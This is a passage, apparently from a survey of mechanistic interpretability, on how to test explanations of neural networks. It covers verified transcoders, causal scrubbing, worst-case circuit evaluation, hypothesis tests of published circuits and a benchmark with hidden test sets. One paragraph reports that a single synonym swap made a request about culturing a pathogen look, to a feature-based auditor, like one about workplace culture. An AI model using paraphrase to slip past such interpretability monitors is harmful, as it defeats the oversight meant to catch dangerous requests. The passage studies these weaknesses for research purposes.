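A more plausible explanation had the same defect. Adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one, and a published benchmark proposed that a language model might track the carry as a separate variable. Pure rotations, the usual choice in distributed alignment search, had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible linear mapping found it in a two-dimensional part of one layer. But deleting those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other components may have compensated, as backup heads do, but the model's addition seems to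 depend very little on the place where it supposedly stores the carry.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. They prove that reversibly rewriting the coordinates within each block, or rearranging the blocks along with their labels, preserves every explanation built on whole blocks. Mixing the blocks always breaks at least one such explanation. For example, suppose we replace two binary variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. Setting $x_1$ to 0 then becomes "copy $y_2$ into $y_1$", which no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. Two researchers whose explanations differ only within blocks agree on what any intervention on a whole block would do, so neither has refuted the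 other.

### What a proof can certify

A mathematical proof can also support an explanation by covering every case in a defined range, whereas tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out on inputs nobody tried. In the dispute over group operations, the third team used proofs this way on small networks.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It studies "interpretable replacement networks", which stand in for part of a model and supply the features that researchers interpret. These include SAEs and transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. The paper defines when a replacement is close enough to the original and uses verification software to prove how close it is, but it does not prove that interpretability is impossible.

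For a transcoder at layer $k$, the definition is

$$\left\| \mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h) \right\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

For any activations $h$ in the region $\mathcal{H}_k$, each number in the transcoder's output must be within $\delta$ of the corresponding number in the MLP's output. The region contains the activations that paraphrases of a sentence produce at that layer, and everything between them. The software proves an upper limit on the largest difference, and deliberately searching for bad cases gives a lower limit.

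Ladner and Althoff first searched for paraphrases that changed which 20 features were most active in five open models. With GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym left an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, equivalent to keeping about 11 of the 20 features. Rephrasing the whole sentence left 0.13, or about five. In one example, replacing one word with a synonym made a sentence about culturing a pathogen activate features about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features would have approved the request.

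Retraining one GPT-2 SAE to make it easier to verify reduced the proven upper limit on its error by about 90 per cent. Yet only two or three of the 20 features were proven to stay active under every paraphrase. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since it changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases and a faithful replacement should change when the model does.

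These certificates apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine them into a guarantee for a whole language model, because the regions they can verify are too small. A certificate also doesn't establish whether a feature's label is right, or whether the replacement has a feature for every concept that matters.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. An explanation's overall error is then

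$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e\big) \right]$$

where $\mu$ says how often each question $q$ comes up and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest possible error. If several are tied, researchers should report them all. For the XOR network, someone who had tested only whole circuits would report that either pair of neurons is sufficient, not choose one.

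Researchers would also compare each finding with specific alternatives, such as the same network with random weights, with one layer reset, or partway through training. With random weights, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any of them. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. As with SAEs on random networks, the words themselves already carry some of the information.

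Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that training mattered, but not that the proposed mechanism is the right one. The proposal also lets proposers choose questions and candidates that favour their own explanation as long as they disclose the choice, which at least gives a refuter something definite to challenge.

### Refutations and rivals

A refuter can succeed in two ways. One is to find an experiment that contradicts the explanation, and the proposer then has to withdraw or change it. The other is to find a rival explanation that passes all the same tests. The original explanation could still be true, but those tests are not good evidence for it over the rival. The proposer can then weaken the claim or look for an experiment where the two explanations predict different results.

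Whether a finding contradicts an explanation depends on the exact claim. In the XOR network, discovering that $r$ and $s$ work on their own contradicts the claim that nothing other than $p$ and $q$ matters, but it is consistent with the claim that $p$ and $q$ are sufficient. A judge therefore needs to know exactly what the proposer said.

The judge also needs to limit how complicated a rival explanation can be. With unrestricted mappings, a refuter could produce a rival to almost any explanation, including a true one, which would show only that the test was too permissive. The refuter's mapping should be subject to the same limits as the proposer's.

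Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They read the defence of distributed alignment search against Makelov's team as partly making this argument, since the method can still help people predict and control a network. Geiger and colleagues, two of whom helped create that method, similarly argue that prediction and generalisation offer the best way to approach the question of which mappings to allow.

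This reply works when the rival explanations agree on everything the user cares about. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on new ones, as "doctor" and "male" would if the translation model were given a sentence about a male nurse. They can also imply different ways to change a network. Either circuit is enough to predict the XOR network's output, but someone who tried to stop the network from computing XOR by deleting $p$ and $q$ would find that its answers did not change.

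## Causal scrubbing: resampling whatever the explanation calls irrelevant

One way to hold proposers to their explanations is to require them in a form that a program can test. *Causal Scrubbing*, posted online in December 2022 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes such a method. The proposer states which parts of the network carry which information. A program then makes the activation swaps that should be harmless if the statement is true, many of them in the same run, and measures how much worse the network performs. The explanation determines the ablation, so the proposer no longer chooses it.

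### From explanation to experiment

Take a network that receives three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is above 3. A researcher believes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. The third number and a further part, C, supposedly play no role. The test has five steps:

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph. Here it has one node for "first number above 3?", one for "second number above 3?" and one for "either?".
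2. The researcher matches each node to a part of the network (A, B and D). Any part without a match counts as irrelevant.
3. A program unfolds the network into a tree, in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. A and B can then receive different inputs in the same run.
4. Working backwards from the output, the program picks substitute inputs. For a matched part, it draws at random from the inputs that give the node the same value. For an irrelevant part, it draws from all the inputs.
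5. The program runs the tree on this mixture and compares its loss with the original network's.

Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7). A's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input. If the explanation is right, the answer should still be yes. In the team's largest experiment on one small network, a single run combined up to 51 inputs.

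The researcher does not have to specify what A's activation looks like when the answer is yes. The test checks only whether inputs the explanation treats as interchangeable are also interchangeable in the network. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is a weaker claim. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change performance. The theory in *Causal Abstraction* relies on similar swaps, but it also includes some that should change the output in a predicted way.

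The team chose resampling over zeros and averages because it better fits what researchers usually mean by "irrelevant". A researcher who calls part C irrelevant usually means that C carries no useful information about the current input, not that the network would work with C deleted. Substituting an activation from another input removes C's information about the current one while keeping C within its normal range. But if a part supplies the same information on every input, resampling can't reveal that the network needs it, as Miller's team found in a compiled network.

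### The share of performance recovered

To turn the result into a score, the team compares three losses:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{chance}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{chance}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{network}}$ is the original network's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{chance}}$ is its loss when the experimenter randomly shuffles its outputs among the inputs. A score of 1 means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0 means that they raised it as much as shuffling did.

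Suppose a network takes two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and always outputs "$a$ AND $b$". A proposer claims that only $a$ matters, so the test keeps $a$ and replaces $b$ with a fresh random bit. When $a$ is 0, the output is 0 either way. When $a$ is 1, the output equals the new bit, but the correct output equals the old one, and the two differ half the time. The error rate is therefore $\frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$.

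For the chance level, the experimenter replaces both bits. The output is then 1 with probability ¼, and so, independently, is the right answer. They disagree with probability $2 \times \frac14 \times \frac34 = \frac38$. Since the original network makes no errors,

$$R = \frac{\frac38 - \frac14}{\frac38} = \frac13$$

A score of a third does in a sense reflect partial understanding, since $a$ matters, but a device that always output 0 would score the same, because it would also be wrong a quarter of the time. A score of zero corresponds to a network that gives the answer for some other, randomly chosen input, which is worse than a sensible guess.

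### Balanced brackets

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a fuller draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues first tried the method on their own explanation of a three-layer transformer. They had trained it to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets balances. A string balances if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no bracket closes before it opens, so "(())" balances but "())(" does not. Earlier work had led the team to think that two attention heads checked the counts and a third checked the order.

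That explanation recovered 88 per cent of the network's performance. The team then added that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket, and the score rose to 93 per cent. The team next added claims about how the heads obtain their information. Explaining the counting heads' inputs lowered the score to 88 per cent. Explaining the third head's inputs lowered it to 77 per cent, or 84 after a correction to the team's account of an earlier head. The final explanation, which included both sets of detail, recovered 72 per cent.

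Each added detail permits more swaps, and each swap can lower the score, so the lower scores don't mean that the explanation got worse. Chan and colleagues concluded that their broad account held up but that some details were wrong or missing.

The 72 per cent looks weaker beside a simple baseline, however. About 26 per cent of the strings balance, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57, against 1.22 for the network under the final explanation. That program would score 87 per cent on the team's scale. The team later conceded that it should have reported this comparison, but still thought the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network gives very confident answers and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Accuracy partly supports this defence, since the scrubbed network was right on 82 per cent of strings,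 while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on about 74 per cent.

### Induction heads

The second application tested an account of induction heads that others had published. Induction heads are attention heads that help a network continue a repeated sequence. If "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in a text, then when "Durs" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

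An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens that match best. In the standard account, the query is just the current token. The key comes from a head in the layer below that records which token came before, so the key for "ley" indicates that "Durs" preceded it. The value is "ley" itself.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of this account in a two-layer network with attention heads but no MLPs. Resampling everything the two induction heads produced raised the network's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the team measured how much of that 0.053 increase each explanation recovered. The table shows the results of scrubbing the query, key and value separately and then together.

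| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as looking only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
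| Add special rules for quotation marks and a few other tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the combined score is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90$ is about 0.36. Errors in different parts of these explanations seem to compound, so a researcher who tests the parts one at a time will overestimate how well the whole explanation does. If the same pattern held, three parts that each recovered 90 per cent would recover only about 73 per cent together.

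The standard account was incomplete, since the heads also draw on other tokens and other first-layer heads. This did not surprise the people who had proposed it in the original paper on induction heads. Some of them guessed roughly the right score when Redwood's researchers described the experiment to them. The test added a measure of the gap and, after each failure, a way to check whether a proposed repair had closed it.

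The team used the score to guide its refinements and then reported the same score as the result. A score that rose from 35 to 89 per cent over five rounds of refinement is weaker evidence than a score of 89 per cent that the team had predicted in advance, though the team also supported the refinements by looking at where the heads attend.

### How a wrong explanation can score well

An incomplete explanation can seem complete if the effects it omits cancel out. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to the score of the right token, an inhibiting head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3. The total is 10, the same as if only the induction head mattered. The team thought an exact cancellation unlikely, but noted that a researcher could produce one by adding helpful parts to the explanation until the score looks right.

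Resampling can also make a network perform better than it really does. Suppose its output contains random interference $N$ from overlapping features, and the proposer redraws the network so that $N$ appears as two equal halves. If the program resamples the halves independently, the interference becomes $\frac12 N_1 + \frac12 N_2$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\tfrac12 N_1 + \tfrac12 N_2\right) = \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(N)$$

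The noise has half its true variance, and the improvement can hide a real gap elsewhere in the explanation.

A more extreme example is a guessing game with easy and hard rounds, equally common. In each round, the model is asked for a bit that it cannot work out. In an easy round it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses and averages half a point. In a hard round it gains 10 or loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its overall average is 0.25 points.

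Now a proposer falsely claims that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. Under this explanation, a hard round whose answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guessed 1. Half of the substitutes for a hard round are therefore easy rounds with the guess needed, and each earns 10 points. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points per round, ten times what the real model gets, because the substitutes from easy rounds supply correct answers to hard ones. A judge would notice such a large surplus if it appeared alone, but might not notice a smaller one that offset a failure.

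When two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't tell them apart. On the translation model's training data, "doctor" and "male" permit the same swaps, so they must get the same score. The problem is milder when properties only tend to occur together. The bracket explanation scored 88 per cent before the team included the check on the first bracket, and the score alone didn't show that a check was missing.

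The score also depends on how common each kind of input is in the data. In the AND example, suppose $b$ is 1 on 90 per cent of inputs instead of half. Resampling $b$ now changes the answer only 9 per cent of the time, while the chance level rises to 49.5 per cent. The claim that only $a$ matters therefore scores 82 per cent instead of 33, although the network and the explanation are the same. Redwood computed its induction scores on tokens selected because induction is especially helpful after them, and the share recovered was lower when the team included all tokens.

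Some claims can't be tested on a given dataset. To check that only three names in a passage matter, the program needs another passage with the same names in the same places, and the dataset may not contain one. The basic method also requires exact matches, so if part of the network tracks a quantity such as the proportion of opening brackets, the program can't substitute an input where the proportion is nearly the same.

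Finally, the score does not penalise vagueness. A proposer who says only that the bracket network as a whole computes whether the string balances gets 100 per cent, because this explanation permits swaps only between strings with the same answer. In the AND example, "both bits matter" also gets 100 per cent. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the induction results, where one version reached the highest score, 91 per cent, by leaving four heads unexplained. The team used its own judgement in preferring the more specific versions, which scored 86 and 89 per cent.

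Causal scrubbing also doesn't penalise an explanation for being too large, for the same reason. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 paper, tests six published circuits separately for whether they preserve the model's behaviour, how well they localise it, and whether they are minimal. The circuit for Python documentation passed the minimality test, but the paper also reports that in two of the six circuits, deleting 20 per cent of the connections made little difference. A causal scrubbing score would not have shown that those connections were surplus.

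### Letting an adversary extend the explanation

Chan and colleagues suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, so they did not expect better arithmetic to fix these problems. They treated an explanation as an argument that a later argument can overturn, and they proposed, as future work, letting an adversary supply the later argument. They credit this idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit.

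In this game, the proposer submits an explanation and the program scores it. The adversary then adds whatever detail will change the network's predicted performance the most. To combine the two, the program allows a swap only if both the explanation and the addition allow it. The combined explanation therefore keeps every relationship that either side considers important. If performance shifts a lot, in either direction, the proposer left out something that matters.

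In the induction head example, the adversary would expose the omissions that cancel by adding the inhibiting head to the explanation. The predicted total then falls from 10 to 7, although the real network still produces 10, so the proposer has to find the missing 3. In the AND example, the adversary adds that $b$ matters. The error rate falls from ¼ to zero, so the claim that only $a$ matters fails.

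The bracket experiments include a case where such an adversary would have helped. When the team split the third counting-and-checking head's input into several terms and resampled them separately, the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. A more detailed explanation should not normally score higher, and the team judged the rise illegitimate. Drawing the terms from different strings had probably removed misleading signals that would have survived if the terms had come from one string. An adversary could insist on drawing all the terms from the same string, which the detailed explanation also permits, and the score would return to 77 per cent.

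But the adversary can only forbid swaps, so it cannot attack an explanation for being vague. If a proposer says only that the whole network produces the answer, forbidding swaps changes nothing. Chan and colleagues recognised that specific explanations would need a separate incentive. They suggested a budget that limits how much randomness an explanation can remove from the resampling, but said they had not thought much about it.

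A harder problem is that the proposer and the adversary may want to divide the network differently. The method lets a proposer replace the network's original structure with any other that computes exactly the same function, for example by splitting one head's output into a sum of terms. If an adversary wants to use a different structure, there may be no way to merge the two. ARC had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

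The team wanted to be able to trust a conclusion without relying on the good will of whoever searched for it, whether a large group of researchers or an automated system. The game comes close to separating proposer from refuter, with a program to do the scoring, but it could not work in general until someone solves the problem of incompatible drawings.

### What the proposer still decides

Even without the full game, a second person could take over several of the decisions that causal scrubbing leaves open.

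| Decision | In the published experiments | What a refuter could do |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide up the network | The proposers chose | Offer a different division and see whether the claim survives |
| Which inputs to use | The proposers chose | Pick other inputs that the claim is meant to cover |
| What to measure | The proposers chose the loss | Ask for the errors on individual inputs |
| Which parts to resample together | A default rule, with exceptions | Demand joint resampling wherever the explanation permits it |
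| How much detail to include | The proposers chose | Insist on detail where the claim is vague |
| What score is good enough | Nobody set a threshold | Agree on one with the judge beforehand |

Causal scrubbing specifies the kind of ablation, but Mahale's results suggest that this alone removes little of the disagreement between circuits. Letting a refuter choose only the inputs might help more than refining the resampling rule further.

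Whether to measure individual inputs is disputed. *Interpretability science*, an essay on a personal website, objects that causal scrubbing produces a single number, that opposite errors can cancel within it, and that nobody can interpret it without knowing how such numbers are distributed. Chan and colleagues had considered comparing the full range of the network's outputs. They decided against it because a proposer would then have to explain behaviour that is just noise, and could match every output while still being wrong about the network's internals. These are good reasons not to demand a perfect match on every input, but they don't show how the numbers are distributed.

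### Use and criticism since 2022

The team soon came to share that worry. In a comment on the Redwood Research post a few months later, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but a score well below that could mean either that it was mostly right with minor omissions or that it was too incomplete to be useful. The researcher proposed using causal scrubbing to search for explanations and then judging them by something else, such as whether they help people construct inputs that fool the network.

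Other people did use the method, mostly on small networks. A commenter on the same post reported that an explanation of how a small network does modular addition (where sums wrap around, as on a clock face) had done well on a home-made version of the test. Two researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of public interpretability puzzles. One of the developers of ACDC, a widely used method for automatically finding circuits, wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired it.

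Causal scrubbing was not used more widely because it can take too much computation. The program follows every path through the explanation separately, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the explanation's size. One reader who welcomed the project also worried that its standard for a genuine circuit was too strict.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later said he still considered the score the most reasonable available measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he described the main contribution as negative results, including mediocre scores for the indirect-object circuit, and thought they had influenced few people outside the team. *Causal Scrubbing* had opened by criticising researchers' use of ad hoc methods to evaluate explanations. Almost two years later, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, made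 the same criticism of most studies.

Shlegeris offered three reasons for the lack of follow-up: the method is annoying to implement, the field does not focus much on checking whether explanations are faithful, and the test makes people's explanations look bad, so they have little incentive to get it working. The third reason matters to the case for separate refuters, which assumes that proposers plan gentler tests than opponents would. But it is one participant's impression, and the effort of implementing the method could explain much of the low uptake without any such motive.

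Redwood is a counterexample. Its researchers applied a strict test to one of their own explanations, published the disappointing scores, and stopped working on interpretability a few months later, partly because of those results. Shlegeris doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of networks larger than toy models, and recommended judging work on model internals by whether it improves performance on practical tasks.

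## Tests on inputs and predictions the proposer did not choose

Redwood's researchers refined their account of induction heads using the same score they reported as the result. A held-out falsification test avoids this by trying an explanation on new inputs or new models, or by checking it against a prediction the proposer made earlier. For the indirect-object circuit that Wang's team proposed in GPT-2 small, a refuter could write new sentences with unfamiliar names, search for the sentences on which the circuit does worst, or look for the same mechanism in another model. Wang's team could also have set a passing score before running any test.

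| Held-out test | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong | Who must hold what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs from the same task | The score was not an accident of the sample | Rare inputs, and the account of how the parts work | Someone else keeps the inputs until the explanation is final |
| The worst inputs a refuter can find | The search turned up no large failure | Anything outside the range searched | The refuter picks the inputs after the proposer has committed |
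| New tasks or models | The method or account carries over | Its accuracy on tasks and models still untried | Someone else chooses them, and reports every one tried |
| Predictions or thresholds fixed beforehand | The proposer did not adjust the standard to fit the result | The standard may be one that a false explanation also meets | An outsider keeps a dated copy of the whole plan |

Who holds the test data matters more when an explanation passes than when it fails. If a refuter publishes a sentence on which a circuit gives the wrong name, anyone can rerun the test, so the failure counts no matter who found it. A pass is convincing only if the proposer could not have tuned the explanation to the test.

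### The worst of a million pairs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested how badly three circuits that other people had proposed fail on their worst inputs. Two were the indirect-object circuit and the circuit for Python documentation. The third, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1673 to 16" with a number above 73.

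For each circuit they drew 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones, and combined them into a million pairs. They applied resample ablation to every connection outside the circuit, taking the substitute values from the corrupted input. They then measured how far the result differed from the full network's output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

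Here $M(t)$ is the probability the full network gives to the next token $t$, and $C(t)$ is the probability the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. If the network were certain of "Mary", the divergence would be $-\ln C(\text{Mary})$, so a value of 0.7 would mean the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of about a half. A value of 5.15 would mean 0.6 per cent, and 14.64 would mean less than one in two million.

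| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Largest, any pairing | Mean, original pairing | Largest, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater number | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The last two columns address an obvious objection to how uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired sentences. In their starting dataset, each corrupted sentence about giving had the same place and object as the ordinary one and differed only in the names. They mixed the sentences freely, so a sentence about a basketball at a house could receive activations from one about a drink in a garden. They defended this by arguing that the proposed mechanism finds repeated names, which has nothing to do with places or objects. When they reran the test with the original pairing, the averages fell sharply.

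The circuit failed differently in the two versions. With free mixing, its top prediction was "them" in eight of the ten worst cases and the correct name in the other two. These cases hardly count against the claim by Wang's team, which was about how the network chooses between two names, not why it predicts a name at all. With the original pairing, the circuit failed at the task it was supposed to explain, and its top prediction in all ten of the worst cases listed was the giver. When Jacob gave a necklace to Stephen, for example, the full network correctly answered "Stephen" and the circuit answered "Jacob" with great confidence. The sentence template names the recipient first, and Miller's team had found that the circuit scores lower on sentences in that order.

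uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involved romantic objects, and suggested that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Their list from the free mixing is weak support, because one sentence about a kiss between Justin and Erica fills four of the ten places. The list from the original pairing is better. It has ten different sentences, and eight of them mention a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although those make up only three of the dataset's eight objects. When the pair grouped all the freely mixed sentences by object, kisses and necklaces again had especially large worst-case errors, but some other objects did badly too. Nobody has yet identified the parts of the network responsible.

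In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted input, whose function had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to answer "file", which was not in the ordinary input. The circuit for greater numbers performed best, and its first choice was a permitted number in all ten of its worst cases. Most of those cases paired a year such as 1694, which leaves only five permitted answers, with a year ending in 01, which leaves nearly a hundred.

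### How many inputs are enough

A refuter who samples at random needs to know how much the sample can rule out. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a bound for percentiles. Suppose a judge wants to be 95 per cent sure that a figure is at least as high as the true 95th percentile of the divergence. With a safety margin of one percentage point, 1,282 independent samples are enough. The judge sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the 1,231st value, which is 96 per cent of the way up.

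That value is too low only if at least 1,231 of the samples fall below the true 95th percentile. Each sample does so with probability 0.95, so the expected number is about 1,218, and

$$\Pr(\text{the value is high enough}) = \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(1282,\, 0.95) \le 1230\big) \approx 0.95$$

The bound applies to the 95th percentile, not the worst case. If a circuit fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,282 will miss every failure with probability $0.9999^{1282}$, or about 88 per cent. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points requires 31,236 samples. The pair's own million combinations are not independent, because each sentence appears in a thousand of them, so the pair advise treating the million as 1,000 samples.

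Their "worst case" is also only the worst of a random sample, and every sentence in it came from the original templates. They did not search deliberately for bad inputs, whereas Ladner and Althoff later did so with paraphrases. A determined refuter would probably find larger failures, so their maxima are lower limits on the true worst case.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A large divergence shows that a circuit is imperfect, but not whether it is any better than an arbitrary piece of the network. Claudia Shi's team addressed both questions in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The strictest part of their work consists of three statistical tests:

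- **Behaviour preserved.** On a random input, the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to score higher on the task. The team allowed the circuit to win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Behaviour localised.** With the circuit removed, how well the rest of the network does on an input should be statistically independent of how well the full network does.
- **Minimal.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the team had added at random.

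| Circuit | Preserved | Localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from hand-written code | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater number | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The greater-number circuit had the smallest worst-case errors of the three that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested, but it failed every test here. One reason is that about half of its connections are unnecessary, which comparing outputs doesn't penalise.

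The test of preserved behaviour counts how often the circuit scores higher than the network and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored 3.55 when the network scored 3.56 would therefore fail, while one that scored 10 points too high on half the inputs and 10 points too low on the rest would pass. A circuit can also pass because the sample was too small to reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this would happen in the first two tests.

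The published circuits do better on the looser tests. The indirect-object and greater-number circuits matched the full network better than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of its connections. For the induction and documentation circuits, the figure was 30 per cent. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fail strict tests.

In the looser tests on the indirect-object and greater-number tasks, removing the published circuit moved the output further from the original than removing the entire network did. This happened when the team replaced activations with those from a corrupted input, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Damage from ablating a circuit is therefore poor evidence on its own that the circuit is the right one.

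Shi's team applied new standards to the original tasks and set-ups, so they did not test whether the circuits hold on other kinds of sentences. Their work is also less independent of the worst-case study than it appears, because Garriga-Alonso took part in both and had earlier worked on causal scrubbing.

### A benchmark with hidden questions

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, points out that the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which fixes the tasks, models, corrupted inputs and scoring. It tests methods rather than individual explanations. One track is for methods that find circuits, and the other is for methods that find a variable, such as the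 carried one in addition, in a network's activations.

Entrants can see the training examples, a validation set and a public test set. They have to upload their circuits for the benchmark's software to score on a private test set, which they can't see. For the indirect-object task, the private sentences use names and objects that appear nowhere in the public training or test sets. Everything else is public, including the kinds of task and the scoring formulas. Some private sets are small. The one for multiple-choice questions about colours has only 50 items, so an accuracy of 90 per cent on it has a margin of error of about 8 points.

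The circuit track starts from faithfulness, rescaled so that a network with everything ablated scores 0 and the full network scores 1:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the right answer beats the answer that would fit the corrupted input. Each entry supplies circuits $C_k$ of several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections upwards, and receives two scores:

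$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task well, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the full network. Circuits that always favoured the right answer exactly as much as the full network does would get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If they favoured it twice as much, their CPR would rise to 2, which looks better, but their CMD would rise to 1, which is much worse.

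*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on the benchmark. Four teams entered, and three submitted circuits, which the organisers scored on the private sets. There was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. An entry that averaged several existing methods scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, since an average faithfulness of 2.43 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. The circuits that performed the task best therefore matched the network's behaviour poorly.

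Trying a method on other models and tasks proved more revealing. The table gives CMD scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 | Colour questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Best existing method listed | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Entry that discards unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Entry that scores whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | not entered |

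Someone who saw only the first column would have concluded that both new methods worked. But the path-scoring method did not do much better than random selection on the same task in another model. Entrants could also choose which combinations to submit, and they left many out. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited computing power may explain the missing entries, but a judge who wants to know whether a method generalises would have to require every combination.

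### What hidden questions can't catch

A private test set stops entrants from memorising the answers, but it can't detect a method that succeeds for the wrong reason on every question of the same kind. In the variable-finding track, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search, and average accuracy in Llama 3.1 rose from 58 to 70 per cent on questions about which country a city is in. Arad and colleagues warned that such a flexible method might build the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Sutter's team had already proved in theory that this can happen.

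Testing on unfamiliar names might have exposed some of this, because the flexible mappings in Sutter's experiments failed on names absent from their training data. The benchmark's indirect-object sentences provide that test, but nobody entered them in the variable-finding track.

Hiding data from entrants is also less effective when some entrants are organisers. Arad and Belinkov, who helped to organise the contest, belonged to the team whose entry discarded unstable connections. Nothing suggests that they used the private questions, but the people holding the data were not independent of the entrants. The original benchmark has a similar overlap, because Geiger helped to create both the benchmark and distributed alignment search, the method that Mueller and colleagues found did best at finding variables. They also found that SAE features did no better than the raw numbers in the activations.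 The benchmark scores a method by how often swapping a variable changes the output as expected. This is a reasonable measure, but it favours distributed alignment search, which is trained to produce those changes.

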